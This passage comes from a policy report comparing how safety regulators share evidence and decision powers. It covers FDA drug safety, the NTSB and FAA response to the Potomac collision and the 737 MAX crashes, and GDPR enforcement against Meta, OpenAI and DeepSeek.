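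The approving office could also decide which evidence outside advisers heard. In March 2003, safety staff wanted the arthritis drug Arava withdrawn, but the office did not let them present their analysis to an advisory committee. It thought the analysis was flawed, and senior managers in the safety office also disagreed with it. In February 2004, the FDA stopped another safety reviewer from presenting evidence that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts in children. That October, after outside experts reviewed the data again, the agency asked for its most serious label warning. Two senior FDA officials later told GAO that it had been a mistake to stop the reviewer from presenting.

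GAO recommended that the FDA track safety problems systematically, and suggested that Congress consider letting the agency require further studies of drugs already on sale. In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA that power. It also let the agency order safety changes to labels on a timetable of weeks, so a company could no longer spend 22 months negotiating a label, as Merck had. The FDA could now also require programmes to control a drug's risks, such as limits on who may dispense it. Companies that disobey can face fines.

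The 2007 law did much more to strengthen the FDA's power over drug companies than to strengthen safety reviewers within the agency. Some critics had wanted an independent safety office, which Kweder called "worth looking carefully at" in Pharmaceutical Processing World's *'Independent' Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004). Congress did not create one, so a reviewer who thought a drug should come off the market still had to persuade colleagues with the authority to act.

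## Aviation safety in the United States and abroad

Congress declined to create an independent office for drug safety, but aviation has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the department, writes the rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Only the FAA can issue American airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. Some proposals for an AI investigation board are modeled on the NTSB.

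### What happens to a recommendation

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of the Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. In practice, the FAA writes the answers that concern aviation. According to the FAA, a recipient doesn't have to do what the Board recommends, but must say what it is or is not doing and why. The deadline therefore does more to prevent silence than delay, because the FAA can meet it by replying that it is still evaluating the recommendation.

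The correspondence can continue long after the first reply, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* states that a recommendation usually takes several years to close. In 2022 the Board told the FAA that it was doing too little about equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that it would do no more.

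The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed 15 recommendations to the FAA in 2025, nine because it was satisfied and six because it had given up, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Another 60 were still open at the end of the year with responses the Board considered unacceptable. The FAA's record over a longer period is better. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed 1,396 recommendations that the Board had sent the FAA since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a newer recommendation. The FAA may have adopted some of the replacements, so the true rate of refusal may be lower.

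Cost explains many of the disagreements between the FAA and the Board. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency's rules must pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the Board can recommend whatever it thinks safety requires. There is a good argument for this division, because investigators who had to weigh costs might stop recommending expensive remedies. But some recommendations then go unadopted through several more accidents. The Board has repeated five times a 2016 recommendation on flight data recorders for charter and other for-hire flights. At least 19 people died in the accidents that prompted it to do so, though recorders would not necessarily have saved them.

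### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Washington's Reagan airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, which the FAA had charted with a maximum height of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath. The gap was smaller nearer the middle of the river. Controllers kept helicopters and jets apart mainly by "visual separation", in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and promises to avoid it. The helicopter's crew reported the jet in sight without having positively identified it.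 They were also above the 200-foot limit, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The FAA had years of radar data on close encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Many of these encounters were probably harmless, because the count includes cases in which one pilot was watching the other aircraft and keeping clear. The 85 encounters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically are harder to dismiss. They happened about twice a month, always while the airliner was arriving.

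| Evidence | Who could see it | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated radar screening | The FAA and a data-sharing programme it runs with industry | The 15,214 encounters, including the 85 closest | Staff reviewed selected encounters one at a time |
| Radar flight tracks | The FAA's air traffic organisation | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to early 2025 | Mostly studies of efficiency |
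| Pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and the data-sharing programme | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year | Airlines and the FAA reviewed them, without identifying the collision risk |
| Collision-avoidance instructions recorded on airliners | Airlines and the data-sharing programme | 78 caused by helicopters in four years | Airlines monitored them |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None near the airport | None |

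### Why the data led to no action

The best-known warning measure could not register conflicts at the height where helicopters crossed the approach to runway 33 at Reagan airport. It counts how often the collision-avoidance system on airliners instructs pilots to climb or descend because a collision seems imminent. The system does not issue these instructions below about 900 feet, because a sudden manoeuvre near the ground is itself dangerous. Reagan looked safer than average on this measure, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked it 114th of 257 airports. Analysts in the data-sharing programme had noticed some risk near bridges farther away, but not close to the runway.

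The automated radar screening did work at low altitude. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters around the airport for human review, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy (2026), the Board's chair, said in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress that reproduced the report's analysis, that the reviewers judged subjectively and concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft can pass alarmingly close without breaking a rule when a pilot has accepted visual separation. Nobody routinely added up the encounters to see where they clustered. In 2022 the FAA started a process that could have done this, but withdrew it for revision after three months and still had no date for introducing it nationwide when the Board reported.

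Controllers in the tower had recognized the danger without these statistics. The Air Current reported that on 24 May 2013, a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided at the same place in much the same way. A group of controllers then proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group could not recall senior managers explaining why they did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

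This loss of information is well documented, since we know which controllers understood the danger and which air traffic managers could have moved the route. It is less clear which manager rejected moving it, and when. FAA rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency could produce no record of one. Some staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one safety specialist would speak only after retiring.

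Outsiders could not easily make up for this. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown how often its helicopters flew too high. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out. The regional airline could not see the FAA's radar data. Even the Board could get the combined results of the radar screening only under an agreement with the data-sharing programme, and the Board generally starts work after an accident.

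The law had not split the decision rights in this case, because the FAA both held the data and controlled the route. They were split only inside the agency, where the people who recognised the danger had no power over the chart. The Board found in January 2026 that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route or act on recommendations, and an overreliance on visual separation. The Board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong.

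The FAA did not have to search for this risk, because the controllers had identified the location and the remedy more than a decade earlier. The agency still deserves some allowance for hindsight, since it oversees hundreds of airports and almost any of them would look dangerous if an investigator searched the data for one kind of accident.

### The FAA's reply and the changes since

The FAA can act quickly after a disaster. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025, six weeks into the investigation, the Board issued an urgent recommendation to close the dangerous part of Route 4 when aircraft were using runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts, which was more than the Board had asked for.

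The broader reforms have been slower. The NTSB sent the FAA 33 final recommendations on 17 February 2026 (NTSB, 2026), and the replies became public 90 days later, on 18 May. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027. It was still "reviewing" or "evaluating" many others. The NTSB will decide whether it agrees that the seven have been fully addressed.

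The longest dispute concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and displays them to pilots. The NTSB has urged the FAA to require it since 2008. The FAA now says it will begin writing a rule, but that Congress may determine the timing and approach. The House and Senate had competing bills. NTSB staff objected to a House version under which a committee would negotiate the rule, because they thought the committee might avoid the requirement.

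In the meantime, the FAA has suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes in most controlled airspace and removed Route 4 from the charts. It audited helicopter routes around other large cities and found discrepancies that local groups must now correct. It is also creating ways to share data on near-collisions. These measures address the failure more directly than a promise to improve safety culture would, although an independent audit of that culture is also planned.

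At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked how the FAA's workforce plan addressed the National Transportation Safety Board's concerns about staffing and time on duty. FAA head Bryan Bedford replied that the agency had adopted an outside panel's staffing model, which produced a staffing target of 12,600, according to AIN (2026). In July, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all 50 of the Board's recommendations, including those to the Army and others, were needed to prevent another such accident.

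### Who certifies an aircraft and who can bar it

The safety of an aircraft type flown worldwide depends heavily on the country where it was designed. That country's aviation authority, which for Boeing aircraft is the FAA, checks the design and issues the type certificate. Other authorities then validate the certificate, usually by examining selected issues and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. This saves a great deal of work, and small countries could hardly repeat the certification of an airliner themselves. The certifying authority must also tell countries that have the type on their registers about any safety action it considers necessary.

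No country gives up its power to refuse an aircraft, however. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, each state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. It can ground aircraft on its own register and bar foreign ones from its airspace without the FAA's consent. Any national regulator can use this strong emergency power within hours, but before 2019 regulators seldom used it against an airliner that the certifying authority still considered safe.

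### The first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. This activated MCAS, software that Boeing had added to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors, and most pilots did not know it existed.

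The same aircraft had nearly crashed the evening before. Its crew had saved it by switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the crew's maintenance entry did not mention switching off the motor or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. Engineers treated the problem as minor, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

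The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The directive did not mention MCAS, but it required airlines to add flight manual instructions for dealing with the fault, mainly by using the same cut-out switches.

In early December, FAA engineers estimated that leaving the design unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the worldwide fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to take months. The FAA thought the directive would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime.

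That was a reasoned decision, because regulators often allow aircraft to fly for a limited time with a known fault and a temporary precaution. But this precaution was weak, because it relied on pilots to recognise an unfamiliar failure among several simultaneous alarms and respond within seconds, which a crew had recently failed to do.

### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died.

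| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 | China grounds its airlines' MAX aircraft, and Indonesia does the same. The FAA tells other authorities that it still considers the type airworthy |
| 12 | Britain bars the MAX from its airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounds it across the EU. The FAA says it has found no basis for grounding |
| 13 | Canada bars the MAX, and the FAA grounds it a few hours later |

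EASA issued two orders, one for MAX aircraft under European control and another suspending foreign airlines' MAX flights to, from and within the EU. Together they closed European airspace to the MAX while the authority that had certified it still called it safe.

The acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, defended the wait by saying that the agency acts on data. Its review of flights by US airlines had found no systematic problem, and on 12 March it said that no foreign authority had supplied data that justified a grounding. The next day, refined satellite tracking showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air one had. A part from the wreckage also suggested that the tail had been set to push the nose down. Elwell later told senators that the United States and Canada had been the first to ground the MAX on the basis of data.

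This view has some merit. Two crashes of the same type of aircraft can have unrelated causes, and a regulator that grounds aircraft whenever the public is frightened will sometimes do so needlessly. China and the EU acted before they could know what had happened in Ethiopia. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, so safety might not have been its only motive.

But the FAA already had evidence that the second crash was unlikely to be a coincidence. It had estimated that an uncorrected fleet of thousands would have a fatal crash every two or three years, but Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 aircraft. At the same rate per aircraft, a fleet that small should have gone decades without another crash. Even if the directive had done nothing, the chance of one within the 19 weeks that passed was around one in a hundred. A second crash so early strongly suggested that the estimate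 was too low or the directive was failing. An unrelated accident to a nearly new airliner was also possible, but modern airliners crash so rarely that this was not a good reason to wait.

No MAX crashed in the three days between the second accident and the FAA's order grounding the plane, so that delay probably caused no deaths. The harmful decision was the one in late 2018 to let the MAX keep flying after the first accident. Steve Dickson, who had become head of the FAA by December 2019, when a House committee released the agency's estimate of the crash risk, conceded that the result of that decision had not been satisfactory.

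Ethiopia's preliminary findings further weakened the FAA's reasoning. The crew had used the cut-out switches, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched its motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew could have recovered if they had reduced engine power and corrected the nose sooner. Even if that is true, the temporary precaution depended on pilots performing better than two crews had in five months.

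### What Boeing knew and others did not

The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role. They knew the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, and the FAA had far too few engineers to replace them. But Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee described a 2012 Boeing simulator test in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the outcome "catastrophic". Certification had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. They may not have been formally required to, which would mean that people acting for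 the regulator could hold safety evidence without having to pass it on.

Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016 and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the extension, but the group that decided what pilots had to learn did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted one of the two the following year, and responsibility for the deception remains disputed, though no one disputes that the group lacked the information.

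A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing had described the changes to MCAS in separate documents, and that the FAA's engineers never had complete information about them. The panel thought the engineers would probably have examined the software more closely if they had.

Foreign regulators had validated the MAX largely on the basis of the FAA's work, so they were unlikely to learn anything Boeing had not told the FAA. After the Lion Air crash they received the emergency directive with its instructions for pilots, but the estimate of 15 crashes was not made public for a year. Any of them could have barred the MAX in December 2018, and one might have done so if it had known of the estimate. They had relied on one authority's assessment, much as the 28 authorities that approved European diesel cars had all relied on one laboratory test.

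### Less reliance on the FAA

EASA reviewed the design of the repaired MAX independently instead of accepting the FAA's findings. Its review included parts of the flight controls that Boeing had not changed, and its own pilots flew the aircraft. The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Canada and EASA let pilots silence a distracting false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, a step the FAA had not adopted. EASA also temporarily restricted certain precision approaches. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

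Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency would also look more closely at future American designs. Closer review requires specialists whom smaller authorities don't have, and it can delay safe aircraft. But it also makes Landau's argument for redundancy more applicable, since EASA is less likely to repeat the FAA's mistakes. Ten weeks was a modest delay for that benefit, given that the aircraft had already been grounded for 20 months.

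Congress changed US aviation safety rules in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and the FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf inside large manufacturers. The law also gives those employees more protection from pressure by their managers.

The FAA has since shown that it can ground an aircraft before it has a full explanation. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until June 2025, when it determined that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left Boeing. However, a hole in the side of an airliner is much easier to interpret than a software fault, and the blowout happened over Oregon, so American investigators could begin work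 at once.

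## Cross-border data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal information in the EU since 25 May 2018. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU form the European Economic Area (EEA). Under the GDPR, if a company has its European headquarters in another member state, a national data protection authority can normally act alone against it only in an emergency, and for at most three months. Countries have much more freedom in aviation, where any country can close its airspace to a foreign airliner without asking the authority that certified it.

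The GDPR gives each company that operates across borders a lead authority, which is the national authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. Meta, X and OpenAI have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on all three, which is why it opened the EU inquiry into Grok. The advantages are that people can complain at home in their own language, the company answers to one regulator, and one decision applies across the EU. But the authority that receives a complaint often cannot act on it, and companies can choose their regulator by choosing where to settle, much as carmakers chose which authority approved their cars.

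### From complaint to decision

Suppose someone in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about a company based in Dublin. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives them four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none of them objects, the draft binds them all. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

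If Ireland rejects an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where every member state's authority has a seat. The EDPB has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can extend the deadline by a month if the case is complex. If it still has no decision, it gets two more weeks, in which a simple majority is enough and the chair breaks a tie. Ireland then has one month to adopt a final decision that complies with the EDPB's.

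This procedure avoids the worst of Scharpf's joint-decision trap, because the other authorities can outvote a stubborn lead authority. However, they cannot vote until the lead authority produces a draft, and the GDPR sets no deadline for the draft beyond "without delay".

### The complaint about Instagram

On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed complaints on behalf of Facebook and Instagram users. Meta, then called Facebook, had told users to accept new terms of service or delete their accounts. The complainants called this "forced consent" to the use of their data, including for behavioural advertising, which is chosen based on what people do online. Meta replied that it didn't need their consent, because it had to process the data to fulfil its contract with them.

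The Facebook complaint reached the Irish supervisory authority through the Austrian authority, and the Instagram complaint reached it through the Belgian authority. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022) gives the dates for the Instagram complaint.

| Step | GDPR deadline | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium passes the complaint to Ireland | None | 6 days |
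| Ireland opens an inquiry | None | 81 days |
| Ireland sends the other authorities a draft decision | None in days, only "without delay" | 3 years 7 months |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ireland responds and refers the dispute to the EDPB | None | 15 weeks |
| The EDPB declares the file complete | None | 8 weeks |
| The EDPB decides | 1 month, extendable to 2, then 2 more weeks | 2 months |
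| Ireland announces its final decision | 1 month | 30 days |

The whole process took more than four years and seven months. The complaint reached the acting body within a week, so almost all the delay was decision delay. More than four-fifths of the time passed before the other authorities saw a draft, while the three steps with deadlines set in weeks or months took only about 7% of it. Under the GDPR, the EDPB's deadline runs from the referral, on 11 August 2022, but the EDPB counted from 5 October, when it declared the file complete. It decided on 5 December, nearly four months after the referral.

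The Irish draft had accepted that Meta did not have to rely on consent. Ten authorities objected, counting the German ones as one, and seven maintained their objections after reading Ireland's response. The EDPB agreed with the critics on the main point, holding that a contract with users did not justify behavioural advertising. On 4 January 2023, the DPC announced fines totalling €390 million for both services, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023).

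### Ireland's defence and its critics

The best defence of the Irish authority is that a fair procedure takes time. The authority let Meta and the complainant comment on a draft inquiry report and then on a preliminary draft decision, and it also let Meta respond to the other authorities' objections. A company facing a fine this large will probably go to court, and if the authority had not heard its side, the court could undo years of work.

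Complexity is a weaker excuse for the time this case took. In its final decision on Facebook, the Data Protection Commission (2022) wrote that the essential facts were "simple and not in dispute" and that only the legal assessment remained. The legal question was new and a great deal of money depended on the answer, but it is hard to see why answering it took more than three and a half years.

The DPC made that remark in response to the complainant, who had accused it of failing to investigate the relevant facts and of misreading the complaint. Every page of the copy of the decision on noyb's website carries a notice that the DPC "reframed" many of the group's positions. This was partly a dispute about the scope of the inquiry, and it lasted for years. The DPC, Meta and noyb were exchanging letters about scope by early 2019, and other authorities raised it in their objections in 2022.

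The dispute also affected which documents the EDPB could read. In September 2022, its secretariat asked the DPC for about 20 documents, including the draft and final inquiry reports and much of the correspondence about scope. The DPC declined. It thought the EDPB already had enough material, and worried that the EDPB might base its decision on documents that the DPC had never put to Meta as part of an allegation. That concern was legitimate, though the secretariat had concluded that both Meta and the complainant had already had access to the documents. The DPC added that it would provide whatever the EDPB itself considered necessary. The DPC withheld the documents openly and deliberately, but this still meant that the EDPB, which had the final say, depended for its evidence on the authority under criticism.

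Complainants have even less access. In February 2023, the EDPB refused to let Lisa Ballmann, the complainant in the Facebook case, see its file on her case. Two years later, the EU's General Court was still hearing her challenge, according to the judgment on Lexploria.

The argument about resources is harder to assess. Ireland has about five million people, but its data protection authority is the lead regulator for companies with hundreds of millions of users across Europe. In the Instagram case, 11 months passed between the final inquiry report and the preliminary draft decision. A staff shortage could explain that gap, but so could a low priority or a difficult legal argument. Extra staff would not have resolved the disagreement about scope.

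The EDPB had also instructed the DPC to investigate further how Meta's platforms processed users' data. The DPC went to court instead, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order an inquiry into matters the lead authority had not examined. On 29 January 2025, the General Court dismissed all three of the DPC's cases in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*. RTÉ reported that the court held that the EDPB can order further investigation and a new decision if the original has "gaps or insufficient analysis". According to IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*, this does not infringe the national authority's independence.

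The ruling stops a lead authority from keeping an issue away from the EDPB by not investigating it. But it does little to reduce delay. The judgment came more than two years after the EDPB's instruction, and a new investigation restarts the slowest part of the procedure.

### Norway's emergency ban

Despite the fines, Meta was still using Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising in July 2023. It based this either on its contract with them or on its "legitimate interest", another justification that the GDPR allows in some circumstances. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, turned to Article 66, which lets any authority concerned skip the normal procedure when people's rights urgently need protection. The authority can act immediately, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months.

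Datatilsynet issued its ban on 14 July. It also imposed a fine of 1 million crowns a day, or about $90,000, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook owner faces EU ban on targeted advertising, Norway says*. Three months of fines would have cost Meta about $8 million, which it could easily afford, so the ban was more useful as a way to get the case before the EDPB than as a financial penalty.

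Article 66 lets an authority that has taken an emergency measure ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks and by only a simple majority. Datatilsynet asked on 26 September for final measures covering the whole EEA, according to EFDPO's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta*. The decision came a month later, on 27 October, one week before the Norwegian fine was due to expire. The EDPB may again have counted the two weeks from the completion of the file. The EDPB (2023) gave Ireland two weeks to ban Meta's behavioural advertising on both legal grounds across the EEA, with the ban taking effect a week after Meta received notice. Datatilsynet said the decision affected about 250 million users.

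Datatilsynet, an authority from outside the EU, obtained a Europe-wide ban in 15 weeks, when the ordinary procedure had not produced one in five years. This comparison slightly understates the ordinary procedure's contribution, because that procedure had already established that Meta could not rely on its contract. Datatilsynet would have found it much harder to prove urgency while that question was still open.

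Other authorities can also put pressure on a slow lead authority without first banning anything. Article 66 lets them ask the EDPB for an urgent decision if the lead authority has failed to act despite an urgent need. Under Article 61, they can ask the lead authority for information or for a particular measure. If it does not report back within a month, they can act provisionally on their own territory without proving urgency. These formal powers are strong, but an authority that uses them publicly accuses another authority of failing, and it will need that authority's cooperation in other cases.

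### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU. There was therefore no lead authority, and each national authority had full powers on its own territory, so the Garante did not need Article 66.

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach, which the Garante learned about from the press. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. After OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month. OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

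The ban produced changes within a month, and some of them helped people far beyond Italy. It worked partly because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and wanted to keep its Italian users. It did not settle whether OpenAI had the right to train its models on personal data, which the Garante continued to investigate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans OpenAI from processing Italians' data |
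| 26 January 2024 | The Garante notifies OpenAI of alleged violations |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland formally recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | A Rome court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of the March 2023 fault. The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted the company's privacy policy and its failure to run an information campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

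The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision without considering any of these findings. The Garante had argued that the violations it punished had ended before Ireland became the lead authority, and that it had sent Ireland its files on the violations that continued. The court replied that nothing in the GDPR supports this distinction between ended and continuing violations. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case passes to a new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. Other national authorities had sent Ireland their files on OpenAI.

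The court also objected on practical grounds that if competence depended on whether a violation had ended, judges would have to examine the merits of a case to find out which authority should have heard it. Two authorities could also end up with different parts of the same case, as had happened here. A single cut-off date is much easier to apply.

Still, three years after the breach, no final decision remained on whether ChatGPT complied with the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only one of its kind. The Garante has removed its own decision from its website, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), though copies remain elsewhere.

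PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* suggests in its title that companies are exploiting the rules. The dates only partly support this in OpenAI's case. The company set up its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and a business with so many European users has ordinary reasons to open an office in Europe. But other companies now have a precedent. A developer under investigation can move the case to another country by establishing itself there before the final decision, and the GDPR sets no deadline for the new lead authority to finish it.

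The court confirmed that Article 66 remains available. If ChatGPT caused an urgent problem in Italy, the Garante could ban the processing again, but the ban would lapse after three months unless the EDPB or the Irish authority acted.

### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no EU establishment when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

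The order against DeepSeek came even faster than the one against ChatGPT, but the Garante had less influence over the company. OpenAI had negotiated ChatGPT's return, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. Enforcing an order against a company with no staff or assets in the country depends heavily on others, such as app stores and internet providers. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores before the order.

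DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, and the order could not withdraw copies that people had downloaded. But someone who runs a copy on their own computer does not send their conversations to DeepSeek, so the copies largely avoided the problem the Garante was trying to solve. They would have mattered more if the models themselves had been giving dangerous advice.

The Garante was more restrained with services whose lead authority was in another country. According to its annual report (Garante, 2026), it addressed its deepfake warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff rather than to the companies.

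### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up these cases with Regulation 2025/2518, signed on 26 November 2025. It sets deadlines for most of the steps that had none (Council of the EU, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2025; official text on EUR-Lex). The rules apply from 2 April 2027. The European Parliament had earlier asked whether differences between national procedures were hindering cooperation, according to the explanation of the original proposal published by the Council of the EU.

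| Step | New deadline |
|---|---|
| Pass a complaint to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case belongs to it | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 in exceptionally complex cases |
| Lead authority revises the draft or refers objections to the EDPB | 3 months |
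| EDPB checks the objections and registers the dispute | 4 weeks after receiving the documents |
| Lead authority adopts a decision to which nobody objected | 1 month |

Under these rules, the Irish draft on Instagram would have been due by about November 2020, even with the full extension, though a dispute over scope could have suspended the deadline. It arrived 16 months after that date. The new limit is still long for AI services, because a developer may replace its model several times in 27 months. The version that people complained about may no longer exist by the time a draft appears.

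The summary of key issues may prove more valuable than the deadlines. It must set out the proposed scope of the investigation, and the other authorities have four weeks to comment. If they cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent decision. In the Instagram case, this could have settled the scope in the first year, instead of leaving it to cause problems into the fifth. Authorities must also share relevant information within a week and keep it in a common electronic file, which the EDPB can access once a dispute reaches it. This would have largely avoided the disagreement over the 20 documents.

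A decision remains valid even if an authority misses a deadline, so a company cannot escape a fine merely because its regulator was slow. Authorities still have a reason to meet deadlines, because a court must take a missed deadline into account when a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint.

Other authorities also gain a limited right to act. If the lead authority extends the 15-month deadline and then misses the extended one, an authority that had warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency. Oddly, if the lead authority misses the 15-month deadline without extending it, the others would still have to prove urgency in the usual way.

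The regulation also tightens the emergency procedure. An authority that wants the EDPB to make its temporary measure permanent must ask at least four weeks before the measure expires, which leaves the authority about two months to prepare its case. If the EDPB orders final measures, the responsible authority must adopt them before the temporary ones lapse. Under these rules, Norway's 2023 request would have been early enough, but Ireland would have had one week to act instead of two.

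In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi acknowledges some improvements but warns that the regulation may entrench old problems and create new ones. It will take years to find out whether it does, because the deadlines for investigations apply only to complaints made, or investigations opened on an authority's own initiative, after 2 April 2027. The first 15-month limits will therefore expire in the second half of 2028. The new rules on disputes and emergencies will also apply to older cases if an authority refers them to the EDPB after 2 April 2027.

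It is also hard to say how typical the Instagram case was, because the GDPR does not require the EDPB to publish how long cases take. The new regulation will require annual figures on cases opened and closed, their average duration, complaints rejected and fines imposed. The required figures do not include the number of objections or the time spent on each step, so the average would show whether cases were getting faster, but not whether the lead authority, the other authorities or the EDPB was delaying them.

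## Proposals for responding to frontier model incidents

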